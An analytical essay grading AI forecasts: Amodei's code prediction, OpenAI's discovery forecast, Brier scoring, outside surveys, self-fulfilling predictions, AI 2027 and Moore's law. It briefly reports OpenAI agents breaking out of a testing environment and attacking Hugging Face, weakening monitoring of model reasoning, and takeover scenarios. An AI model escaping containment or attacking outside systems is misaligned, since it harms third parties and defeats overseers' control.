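Amodei predicted in his Council on Foreign Relations talk that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". He didn't specify whose code he meant.

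If Amodei meant the whole software industry, he was clearly wrong. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded that the predicted transformation hadn't materialised. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt tested the more charitable reading, that Amodei meant Anthropic's own code. Seven months after the talk, Greenblatt estimated that AI was writing about half of the code the company merged. A few teams had reached 90 per cent, and the whole company might have come close if single-use scripts were also counted. Greenblatt's sources included private conversations with employees, so readers couldn't check his estimate.

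Amodei judged his prediction more favourably, telling Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to many teams, but journalists had already picked up his first answer. In January 2026, Anthropic's Boris Cherny put the company's share at "pretty much 100%", Fortune (2026) reported. Four months later, Anthropic's official figure for merged code was more than 80 per cent. The Decoder reported that figure inconsistently, giving over 90 per cent in its headline and more than 80 per cent in its text.

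Measured by merged code, Amodei's prediction was wrong after six months and still not clearly right after fourteen. It was more accurate about the direction of change. Claude's share had been in the low single digits shortly before he spoke, so someone who dismissed him and expected 20 per cent by mid-2026 would have been much further off. His prediction about "essentially all" of the code is harder to judge because he said only that it "may" happen. Greenblatt noted that people often leave out that word when they quote him.

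### Small discoveries

OpenAI made the opposite mistake. In *AI progress and recommendations*, published on 6 November 2025, the company said it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. It was "pretty confident" that systems would make "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond.

The first part of OpenAI's forecast, that AI would make very small discoveries, came true early in the year. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) describes how mathematicians used a Gemini model on about 700 open questions left by Paul Erdős and obtained 13 solutions. They found one of the 13 problems interesting and called it "slightly non-trivial". By November, AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so larger discoveries came more than a year before OpenAI's date for them.

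OpenAI's forecast was technically correct, because a system that makes large discoveries can also make small ones, and one that arrives in 2026 will presumably still be available in 2028. But a university that had used the forecast to plan its mathematics department would have been badly misled. Resolution criteria that count a forecast as true whenever events exceed it can hide a large error.

Inside access didn't reliably prevent this kind of underestimate. As late as May 2026, Clark wrote that AI couldn't yet invent radical new ideas. Ten years after DeepMind's Go program played "Move 37", a famously inventive move, nothing more impressive had replaced it, and he took this as a weakly discouraging sign. He may still be right about radical ideas, since a proof of an old conjecture doesn't have to contain one. He also suspected that mathematics and computer science might be unusually easy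 for AI, which would make progress there a poor guide to other fields.

### Clark's forecast and the Brier score

Clark put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 60 per cent by the end of 2028 and 30 per cent by the end of 2027. That forecast is still unresolved.

Clark worded the event in more than one way. At the start of the essay, it is a system that "could plausibly" build its own successor autonomously, and near the end it is a frontier model that "is able to" train one. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that a person would be able to ask such a system to make a better version of itself, and it would do so "completely autonomously". The first version could come true without anyone observing it, because a model that could plausibly build its successor might never be used to do so. Clark also thought a small demonstration, with a model well behind the frontier, was likely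 within a year or two, and anyone judging the forecast would have to decide whether that counts.

Unlike most developers' statements, Clark's forecast at least has numbers that others can grade. The usual method is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. If Clark's event happens by the end of 2028, his 60 per cent earns (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. If it doesn't, he gets 0.6², or 0.36. Adding his forecast for the end of 2027 gives these possibilities:

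| When the event happens | Score for 30% by end of 2027 | Score for 60% by end of 2028 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.325 |
| During 2028 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.125 |
| Later or never | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.225 |

Clark would do worst if the event came early, even though he had warned about it more loudly than most people.

The score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true chance is 60 per cent, a forecaster who says so can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24, while one who exaggerates to 90 per cent can expect a worse score of 0.33. But a forecaster who knows nothing and says 50 per cent gets 0.25, which is so close to the honest expert's expected score that one event isn't enough to tell the two forecasters apart.

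Greenblatt used a related method to grade the prediction about code. He interpreted "three to six months" as a 65 per cent chance of success within six months, which leaves 35 per cent for failure. A forecaster who had given failure 75 per cent would have assigned just over twice the probability to what happened. Each doubling counts as one "bit", and Greenblatt guessed that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit. Neither man had published a probability in advance, so Greenblatt reconstructed both after he knew the outcome.

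Some of Clark's other predictions can be checked sooner. Besides the Nobel-level breakthrough by May 2027, he expected companies led by AI to be earning millions within 18 months and two-legged robots to be assisting workers within two years. TechCentral.ie reported no probabilities for these, so they can't be given a Brier score, but a few clear hits or misses would still be informative.

### What outsiders expected of 2025

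The best record of outside forecasts comes from a survey by the AI Digest, which asked people around the start of 2025 what AI would achieve by the end of the year. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 forecasters with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The participants were far from representative of the public, or even of AI researchers. Most had found the survey through social media or the AI Digest's newsletter. Nearly three quarters had some experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

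| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
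| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who named technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The accuracy on FrontierMath is less impressive because OpenAI's o3 had already raised the best score to 24 per cent, and the organisers later updated the figures they showed to participants. The forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified and too pessimistic about OSWorld and Cybench. They were partly forecasting what companies would disclose, since some of them thought developers would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

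Their largest proportional error was on public concern, which they expected to be about three times as high as it turned out. Epoch AI was more struck by their error on revenue, which for the three companies was nearly double the forecast. The survey used an outdated starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But Epoch AI calculated that even with the right figure, $6.4 billion, the forecasters' usual growth rates of two to three times a year would have given at most about $19 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times. The forecasters underestimated how much customers would spend even though they were probably more bullish about AI than almost anyone.

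Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. Their median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for model autonomy, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts had Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of about 0.26, so participants would have done slightly better by answering 50 per cent every time. Three questions are too few to say much about their skill. The weapons forecast was too low mainly because participants underestimated how much AI could help people without expert knowledge.

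OpenAI's control over these ratings matters more for independence. OpenAI wrote the definitions, tested the models and announced the results. Outsiders had also forecast the answer to a fourth question, on AI's ability to persuade people, but nobody could resolve it after OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later. Someone can therefore predict next year's benchmark results well and still be wrong about the next decade. People who think human-level AI is far off may expect rapid progress on tests but doubt that the tests measure what matters.

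### Researchers inside and outside the companies

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) compared insiders with outsiders more directly. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so in the past, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. They recruited ten of the 25 through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. People who agree to an hour's interview about self-improving AI are also probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

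The company researchers mostly thought that steady improvements would lead to automated AI research. The academics more often expected major obstacles, such as AI's inability to come up with original ideas or tell good ones from bad. In a later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) reported that 12 of the 21 participants with a clear view expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers.

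These views can't be scored because the interviewees weren't asked for probabilities and dates on a common set of questions, but a few remarks can be checked. One company researcher thought AI might need another five doublings to handle tasks that take a person 40 hours, which implies a starting point of about an hour and a quarter. At one doubling every four months, the recent rate Anthropic reports, AI would reach 40 hours in spring 2027. By April 2026, Mythos Preview could already handle tasks of at least 16 hours, little more than one doubling short of 40, so progress on this measure has been faster than even that rate implied.

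Field also wrote that AI had passed some of the participants' milestones since the interviews, including top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That example is doubtful because his paper dates OpenAI's gold medal to August 2025, when the interviews began. The ability to run a cycle of machine learning experiments without help is a better example. Field cites a system built by AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that changes code, trains a model, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. But this is a demonstration, and the participants disagreed about whether such cycles would build on each other and keep speeding up. Sixteen expressed some doubt that they would.

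The participants gave three explanations for the divide between companies and universities. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies. Once there, they see results before anyone else and get used to models exceeding expectations. The companies also need to impress investors. Only the second explanation gives outsiders a reason to trust company researchers more than academics, and the interviews can't show how much of the divide it accounts for.

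Academics have incentives too. A company researcher told Field and colleagues that people at universities avoid the subject for fear of losing funding. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. An academic with no ties to developers may therefore still lean towards slow forecasts.

### An outsider who expected less

Greenblatt's scepticism about powerful AI looks justified so far, but he seems to have underestimated progress in 2026. In November 2025, he expected that by the end of 2026 AI would make engineers at AI companies about 1.75 times as fast and complete tasks nearly a day long. He noted that, on METR's trend, AI would complete 16-hour benchmark tasks about half the time by then. Mythos Preview reached that level in April 2026.

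Greenblatt was further off on the overall pace of research. He didn't expect AI to speed up progress dramatically until it was close to automating engineering, and he thought that even engineers working ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70 per cent faster. By METR's best guesses, AI alone was already making Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks about 70 per cent faster by October. Either engineers had sped up far more than he expected, or faster engineering speeds up progress more than he thought, or METR's estimate is too high. Most of the evidence that might settle this is redacted from METR's report.

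Greenblatt said in advance what would change his mind, which made his forecast easy to learn from. If engineers were three times as fast by June 2026 and AI usually completed tasks that take several weeks, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to perhaps 15 per cent. He thought Anthropic should admit that its forecast had failed if 2026 went as he expected.

### Why there is no fair comparison yet

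The survey participants, OpenAI and Amodei were answering different questions, so their results don't show who forecasts best. The survey participants predicted benchmark scores twelve months ahead, which people can estimate by extending a line on a chart. OpenAI predicted scientific discoveries, and Amodei predicted how a company would work. Not all of the survey participants did well individually, either. The figures above are medians of many answers, in which people's errors partly cancel out, whereas Amodei's forecast came from one person.

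The closest thing to a direct comparison is between Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 and Greenblatt's estimate that the chance of this was 6 per cent. Greenblatt's Brier score will be 0.004 if powerful AI doesn't appear by then and 0.88 if it does, while Anthropic's will be 0.25 either way. But Anthropic's score depends on the 50 per cent probability that Greenblatt assigned to its forecast, and the company could reply that it only said powerful AI "could" arrive.

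Few of the developers' forecasts have been resolved, and the famous ones aren't a random sample. People quote Amodei's forecast of 90 per cent because it was bold and had a short deadline. Hundreds of duller predictions by developers' staff, right and wrong, have probably been forgotten. Companies can also repeat the forecasts that went well and drop the others. They also have partial control over some results. Anthropic could raise Claude's share of its code by encouraging staff to use Claude for everything, and OpenAI met its research intern goal by its own definition.

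If developers exaggerated simply to attract investors, their forecasts should consistently have been too early. Amodei's forecast for code was too early, but OpenAI's forecast for discoveries was too late. A developer could also have a reason to understate progress. OpenAI made its modest prediction in a post arguing that AI at around that level of capability needed little extra regulation, and a forecast of faster progress would have fitted that argument less well. There is no evidence that this influenced the wording.

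There is better evidence of bias in how developers grade forecasts than in how they make them. Amodei called his prediction "absolutely true" when it was true only of some teams, and he had an obvious interest in saying so. Greenblatt was more worried about this claim than about the bold prediction itself, and said he would praise chief executives who made specific short-term forecasts and admitted when they were wrong.

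Inside knowledge hasn't produced a clear advantage either. Amodei could check the share of Anthropic's code that Claude wrote at any time, yet he misjudged what it would be six months later. Clark says he based his forecast mainly on public information. But the company researchers Field interviewed expected a clearer path than the academics did, and progress has been fast since. To measure how much inside access helps, the AI Digest could ask developers' staff to answer its next survey by the same deadline as everyone else, then publish their scores separately.

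## How published forecasts change what they describe

Forecasters who use the Brier score assume that predicting an event does not change how likely it is. This assumption holds for rain but may not hold for AI. When a large company announces a date for automated research, its staff, investors, rivals and regulators may all act on the announcement, and their actions may change when automated research arrives.

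In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) described a sound bank that failed because its depositors heard a rumour that it was insolvent and all withdrew their money at once. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that starts out false and comes true because people act on it. The prophet can then cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along, which Merton called a "reign of error". In a footnote he mentioned the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that fails because people react to it. Neither happens in astronomy, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't alter its orbit.

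Merton could call the rumour of insolvency false because he had invented the bank and made it solvent. Nobody knows when AI would reach a milestone if nobody published forecasts about it, so it is hard to tell a self-fulfilling forecast about AI from one that was simply right.

### A forecast that moves its own date

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast always invalidates itself, because people change their behaviour when they hear it. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a forecaster can, in principle, find a forecast that matches the outcome it causes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a short version of the proof, which requires only that small changes in the forecast never cause sudden jumps in the outcome.

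A toy model shows how this works. Suppose a forecaster announces that a milestone is *F* years away, and that it then takes *T* years, where

*T* = 4 + 0.5*F*

Suppose a milestone arrives in four years plus half the number of years forecast, because people hurry when the forecast is shorter. Only a forecast of 8 years comes true (4 + 4 = 8). After a forecast of 2 years, the milestone arrives in 5 (4 + 1 = 5). That forecast is wrong by three years, but the milestone also arrives three years sooner than it would after a forecast of 8. Someone who graded the forecast only on accuracy would miss that it sped up the milestone, which is its main effect.

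Now suppose that early dates alarm governments into slowing development. Reversing the sign of the effect, and changing the constant so that 8 still comes true, gives

*T* = 12 − 0.5*F*

A forecast of 2 years delays the milestone to 11 years. A forecast of 14 years brings it forward to 5 years, perhaps because nobody sees a reason to intervene.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought this idea into machine learning, where a model's predictions can change the data it later learns from. For instance, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a model stable if, once people have reacted to its predictions, the new data give no reason to change it. In the first toy model, the stable forecast is 8. Ignoring the time between forecasts, a forecaster who started at 2 and kept correcting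 for people's reactions would publish 5, then 6.5, then 7.25, approaching 8.

Corrections like these don't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues proved that they do under certain conditions, one of which is that predictions influence outcomes weakly enough. If the toy model were *T* = 1.5*F* − 4, a forecast of 8 would still come true, but a forecaster who started at 7 would move to 6.5 and then 5.75, further from 8 each time. Hardt (2026) proved in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that a suitably restrained version of the process can converge even when predictions have a very strong influence, as long as part of the outcome doesn't depend on them. The difficulty of AI research is presumably such a part.

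There may also be no forecast that remains correct once published. Suppose governments pause AI development whenever the leading forecast for a milestone is under five years, and the milestone takes ten years with a pause and four without. A forecast of four years then causes a pause, so the milestone takes ten, while a forecast of ten years causes no pause, so it takes four. The forecaster can avoid this problem only by publishing both numbers and saying when each applies.

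The Brier score also rewards honesty less reliably when a forecast influences the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose an event's true chance is 70 per cent plus a tenth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50 per cent. The stable forecast is about 72.2 per cent, and its expected Brier score is 0.2006. A forecast of 75 per cent is slightly too high, because publishing it raises the true chance only to 72.5 per cent. Yet its expected score is better, at 0.2000, because it makes the event more predictable.

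Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to predict well: learning how the world works and steering the world towards the prediction. OpenAI can do both, while an amateur on Metaculus has little ability to steer.

### Who acts on a forecast

It is much harder to show that a forecast changed the course of AI than to tell a story in which it did. The influence is documented if someone names a report that changed their mind. But if a company calls for slower development three months after a rival did, the timing alone doesn't show that the rival influenced it.

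A developer's forecast can affect the outcome most directly through the developer's own research plan. Pachocki described OpenAI's dates for the research intern and the automated researcher as internal goals, so the company had presumably organised its research around them before the livestream. The plan affects when the milestones arrive, but OpenAI could have had the plan without publishing it. Publication may add some pressure, since staff don't want to miss a public deadline. OpenAI declared the intern finished in the month it had named, which could reflect a self-fulfilling target, a good plan or a generous definition. The public deadline did not rule out delays. Kahn reported that OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

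Investors may react to a forecast within days. In February 2026 the investment research publisher Citrini released a scenario for 2028 in which AI agents disrupt the whole economy and share prices suffer. thezvi, in *AI #157*, wrote that the scenario seemed to have moved the stock market directly, though most shares other than those of credit card companies had largely recovered. This is one commentator's reading of the timing. Even if he was right, moving share prices does not by itself speed up AI. For that, a forecast would have to help developers raise money that they then spent on chips or staff.

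Beliefs about rivals have had a clearer effect. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Kaplan explained that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). The company was acting on a prediction that its rivals would continue. If every developer makes the same prediction, they all continue and the prediction comes true. Similarly, in one of Merton's examples, two countries believe war is inevitable and arm themselves against each other, which helps bring the war about.

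Forecasts also spread vocabulary. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, said that "AGI" made sense when AI systems could only play chess or Go but means less now that they are fairly general, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. OpenAI has since moved on to "recursive self-improvement", or RSI. Anthropic's Clark said in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* that it was best to "socialize the concept", and that the company wanted lawmakers to understand it before they began hearing about it in earnest. OpenAI also helped spread the idea, publishing a post about RSI in December 2025, six months before Anthropic's paper on it.

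The change in vocabulary from AGI to recursive self-improvement (RSI) makes forecasts harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the public can see much of that work. RSI is harder to observe because it happens inside a developer's laboratory.

### "When AI builds itself"

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the length of the tasks AI could reliably complete had been doubling about every four months, so tasks that take a skilled person days might come within reach in 2026, and tasks that take weeks in 2027. They described three possible futures. In one, progress stalls, which they thought unlikely. In another, AI does most of the development while people choose the direction, and they thought the evidence pointed this way. In the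 third, AI systems build their own successors, and small flaws in today's models could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control.

Favaro and Clark wanted the world to be able to slow the development of the most advanced AI, or halt it for a time. Doing so would require several leading companies in different countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped. They compared the task to nuclear arms control but thought it harder, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Earlier verification systems took decades to build, and they wrote that the world does not have that long.

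Only that last step really needs the forecast. If RSI were thirty years away, governments could take their time building a verification system. Yet the paper gives no date or probability for RSI and describes it as "not inevitable". This is enough to justify preparing for a pause, since people insure their houses against fires that probably won't happen, but it isn't enough to decide when to begin one. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that an agreement would have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who adjudicates, but they left these questions open.

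Clark made the same connection in his own essay. He gave a more definite forecast, "within the next two years, and possibly sooner", and included an almost identical sentence about slowing down. Clark also reprinted a joint statement backed by, among others, the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. It likewise began with the belief that companies could be close to automating AI research, and it concluded that society may need "the option to buy time".

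Journalists quickly asked about Anthropic's motives. Nolan pointed out that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing the week before and had just been valued at $965 billion. Some observers wondered whether the paper was meant to excite investors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it wanted rules that would slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects this. Nolan also noted the irony of calling for a pause a few months after abandoning a promise that might have required one.

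The timing of the listing is only circumstantial evidence. Clark's stated aim of preparing lawmakers is direct evidence of at least one motive, though the company may have several. Anthropic risked little by calling for a pause, even if that seems an odd way to attract investors. It said only that it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did too, and Nolan thought such an agreement unlikely.

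The paper's effect on policy is also uncertain. In September, OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common and that companies' safety frameworks would become mandatory. He wrote this three months after Anthropic's paper, but he had reasons of his own. His company's agents had just attacked another firm, and he thought monitoring a model's written reasoning was becoming less reliable. By November, Amodei had published an essay with a five-part plan for AI legislation, thezvi reported in *AI #197*. The essay shows that Anthropic continued its own campaign, but not that anyone had listened. Anthropic promised to hold discussions with policymakers, researchers and other companies and to publish the results, which could provide better evidence of the paper's influence.

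The coverage may have mattered more than the text. According to Nolan's headline, Anthropic was urging "a global pause on development", but the company had asked for the ability to pause and attached conditions. A government or rival that reacted to the headline was reacting to a stronger proposal than Anthropic had made.

### AI 2027

Independent forecasts can also change what people do. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario AI 2027. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027 and quickly produces systems far more capable than people. In one of its endings, these systems wipe out humanity.

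Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to the AI 2027 scenario the following month, in an interview about the AI arms race between the United States and China, Antena 3 reported, citing The Guardian. It isn't certain that he meant AI 2027, and a politician can mention a scenario without changing any policy. If he did mean it, the example also shows how little control forecasters have over how their work influences people. The group wanted to warn people about a race, but a reader who concludes that the other side is about to win may want to race faster.

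The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told The Independent in *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* that he rejected its timeline but thought it had started important discussions about reducing the risks. A forecast can therefore be influential without being accurate, in practice as well as in the toy model.

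The year in the title was also easy to misread. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to take over coding, but they did not think this was more likely than not to happen by then. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20 per cent chance and every other year less, and still expect to wait until 2030. When Kokotajlo later gave a date around 2030, he wrote on X that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published".

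### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has published its changes of mind, which makes it possible to see what caused them.

| Published | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI takes over coding | 2027, as the most likely year |
| December 2025 | AI takes over coding | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | AI takes over coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 (Kokotajlo), about 2030 (Lifland) |
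| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (all the forecasters) |

A superhuman AI researcher is roughly a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is harder to reach than automated coding, so the move to 2027 was larger than it appears in the table.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes the December 2025 delay in significant part to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic was directly relevant to that assumption. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's best guesses that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of reaching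 that speed-up by November, which was also five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027. They documented the influence of METR's report, which they called the "single biggest source" of their revision.

The group filtered the results of its main model instead of simply adopting METR's number. The model simulates many futures, each with different assumptions, and the group kept only the simulations in which AI had produced a speed-up of about 1.7 by November 2026. In the median simulation that remained, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2027. When the group also required AI's contribution to have been 1.2 in May, the dates became later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. But the filtered result depends on simulations that the group had thought very unlikely three months earlier, so any flaw in them would affect the new date.

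The agreement among their methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. One extrapolates Anthropic's index of how much of its research is led by AI, another uses staff's own estimates of how much more they get done with AI, and the main model relies on METR's reading of Anthropic's records. If developers have overstated AI's contribution, several of the methods will predict dates that are too early.

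Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, also gave shorter timelines in November. He estimated a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. In an interview quoted at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), he named two large updates from the previous two months: AI's performance on research in mathematics and computer science, and the reporting from METR and Anthropic.

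METR's report clearly influenced Christiano, but he was already alarmed before he read it. He had told journalists in October that large parts of AI development would soon be extremely hard for people to follow, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Anyone who saw only his November lectures might think he got those views from METR.

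thezvi thought that many of the revisions were overdue. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar acceleration for months, and he asked whether people had really needed METR staff to confirm it. One possible answer is that they had, because they didn't trust the companies' own accounts. Another is that METR published something new, namely the scores of several unreleased models. The public evidence can't separate these explanations. If the first is right, an outsider's endorsement can move opinion far more than the same claim from a developer, and it matters a great deal whether the outsider is actually independent.

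The number of people who changed their minds is also a poor measure of how strong the new evidence was. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small circle of people (Christiano, for instance, is married to METR's Cotra). They read the same redacted report and one another's reactions to it. One sceptic of rapid self-improvement concluded that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

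### Moore's law and the chip industry's roadmap

Moore's law is the best-known example of a technical forecast that became a plan. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. According to the Computer History Museum, he first wrote the forecast as an internal document meant to encourage his company's customers to adopt the most advanced technology, so it began partly as sales material, like many AI forecasts. In 1975 Moore found that his prediction had held, but he forecast that the doubling would slow to once every two years.

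Later the industry planned around the trend. American companies began a national roadmap in 1992, which became international in 1998 and continued until 2016, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government worked out what each major technology would have to achieve over the next 15 years (National Research Council, *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors*, 2004).

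No chipmaker could keep up the pace of Moore's Law alone. Each needed other companies to develop new machines and materials years in advance, and those companies would invest only if they expected customers to be ready. A roadmap solved this problem by giving them all a shared date. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) describes how the law became a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The engineer Wally Rhines disagrees, arguing that manufacturers get better at anything they make repeatedly and that the cost of an electronic switch had been falling along the same curve since the days of vacuum tubes, long before Moore. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* takes this to mean that the law was inherent in the technology. But a learning curve usually relates cost to the total number of units produced, not to time. If the roadmap persuaded companies to build factories sooner, their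 costs also fell sooner. Learning may explain why costs fell, and the roadmap may partly explain why they fell so regularly.

OpenAI's roadmap, like the chip industry's, gives many people a date to work towards. Power companies and data centre builders could use that date much as chip equipment makers used theirs. However, outsiders could count the transistors on a chip with a microscope, whereas OpenAI measures its automated researcher itself. And because many organisations wrote the chip roadmap together, no single company could redefine success.

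### Forecasts meant as warnings

Unlike chipmakers, who wanted their forecasts to come true, some AI forecasters hope theirs won't. Kokotajlo and his colleagues want an industry-wide pause. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast as they can. He hopes the real risk is much lower because he doesn't expect them to. Forecasters like these publish in order to change what happens. If governments act on a warning and nothing terrible happens, the forecast has served its purpose even though the outcome it predicted didn't occur.

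The argument is sound, but it lets forecasters excuse any miss by saying that the warning worked. It may also tempt them to exaggerate. In the self-defeating version of the toy model, a forecaster who wants more time to prepare should publish 2 rather than 8, because that delays the milestone by three years. In the other version, the same exaggeration brings the milestone three years closer. Nobody knows which version better describes AI, and different audiences probably react in opposite ways, so a forecaster who exaggerates to gain time may bring the milestone closer instead.

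Warnings can also damage the credibility of later ones. In *AI #194*, thezvi expected some people to treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that concerns about AI safety were foolish, and told readers to prepare for the possibility that life in 2029 would look mostly normal. He thought forecasters should lose some credibility in that case, about as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have deserved to lose if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016, when he gave Donald Trump a better chance than others did. Christiano estimates a two in three chance that superintelligence won't arrive within a year even if nobody slows down. If it doesn't, his Brier score will be 0.11, much better than the 0.44 he would get if it did.

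Forecasters could less easily excuse a failed prediction by saying that their warning changed the outcome if they stated what the prediction assumes. The AI Futures Project's dates assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and Christiano attaches a similar condition to his. If development continues at full speed and the milestone doesn't arrive, these forecasters can't use that excuse. But the condition also needs resolution criteria, set beforehand, for how long or widespread a pause must be to count as substantial. OpenAI's pause of some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face was deliberate, but without such criteria forecasters could disagree about whether it was substantial.

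## Outside forecasters and public panels, and their ties to developers

When the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, it relied mainly on METR, and METR had relied on Anthropic's records. Outside forecasters often rely on one another in this way, so one forecaster's tie to a developer can affect the others.

Five organisations supply much of the outside evidence about the pace of AI: Epoch AI, METR, Metaculus, the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts and has Philip Tetlock as its chief scientist. None of them belongs to a developer, but each needs something that developers have. Their largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

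| Organisation | Funding | Evidence | Definitions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Mostly Coefficient Giving; some contracts with AI developers | Public data and its own tests of released models | Its own, though OpenAI commissioned its best-known benchmark | Its own decision, except for private reports to clients |
| METR | Donors and governments; free tokens from developers, but no money | Includes unreleased models and internal records | Mostly its own | Developers can hold back confidential evidence |
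| FRI | Large grants from Coefficient Giving | Mostly published benchmarks and statistics | Its own questions, often about other people's benchmarks | Its own decision |
| Metaculus | Large grants from Coefficient Giving; developers donated credits for one tournament | Whatever its users can find | Its own rules and administrators | Its own decision |
| AI Futures Project | Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large donor | Published figures, including METR's | Its own | Its own decision |

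### Who pays

Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving worth about $47.8 million, of which $22.7 million came in October 2026. The nine grants make up about 96 per cent of the donations for which Epoch AI gives an amount. The list names the AI companies that Epoch AI has worked for but doesn't show what they paid, so readers can't compare its commercial income with its grants.

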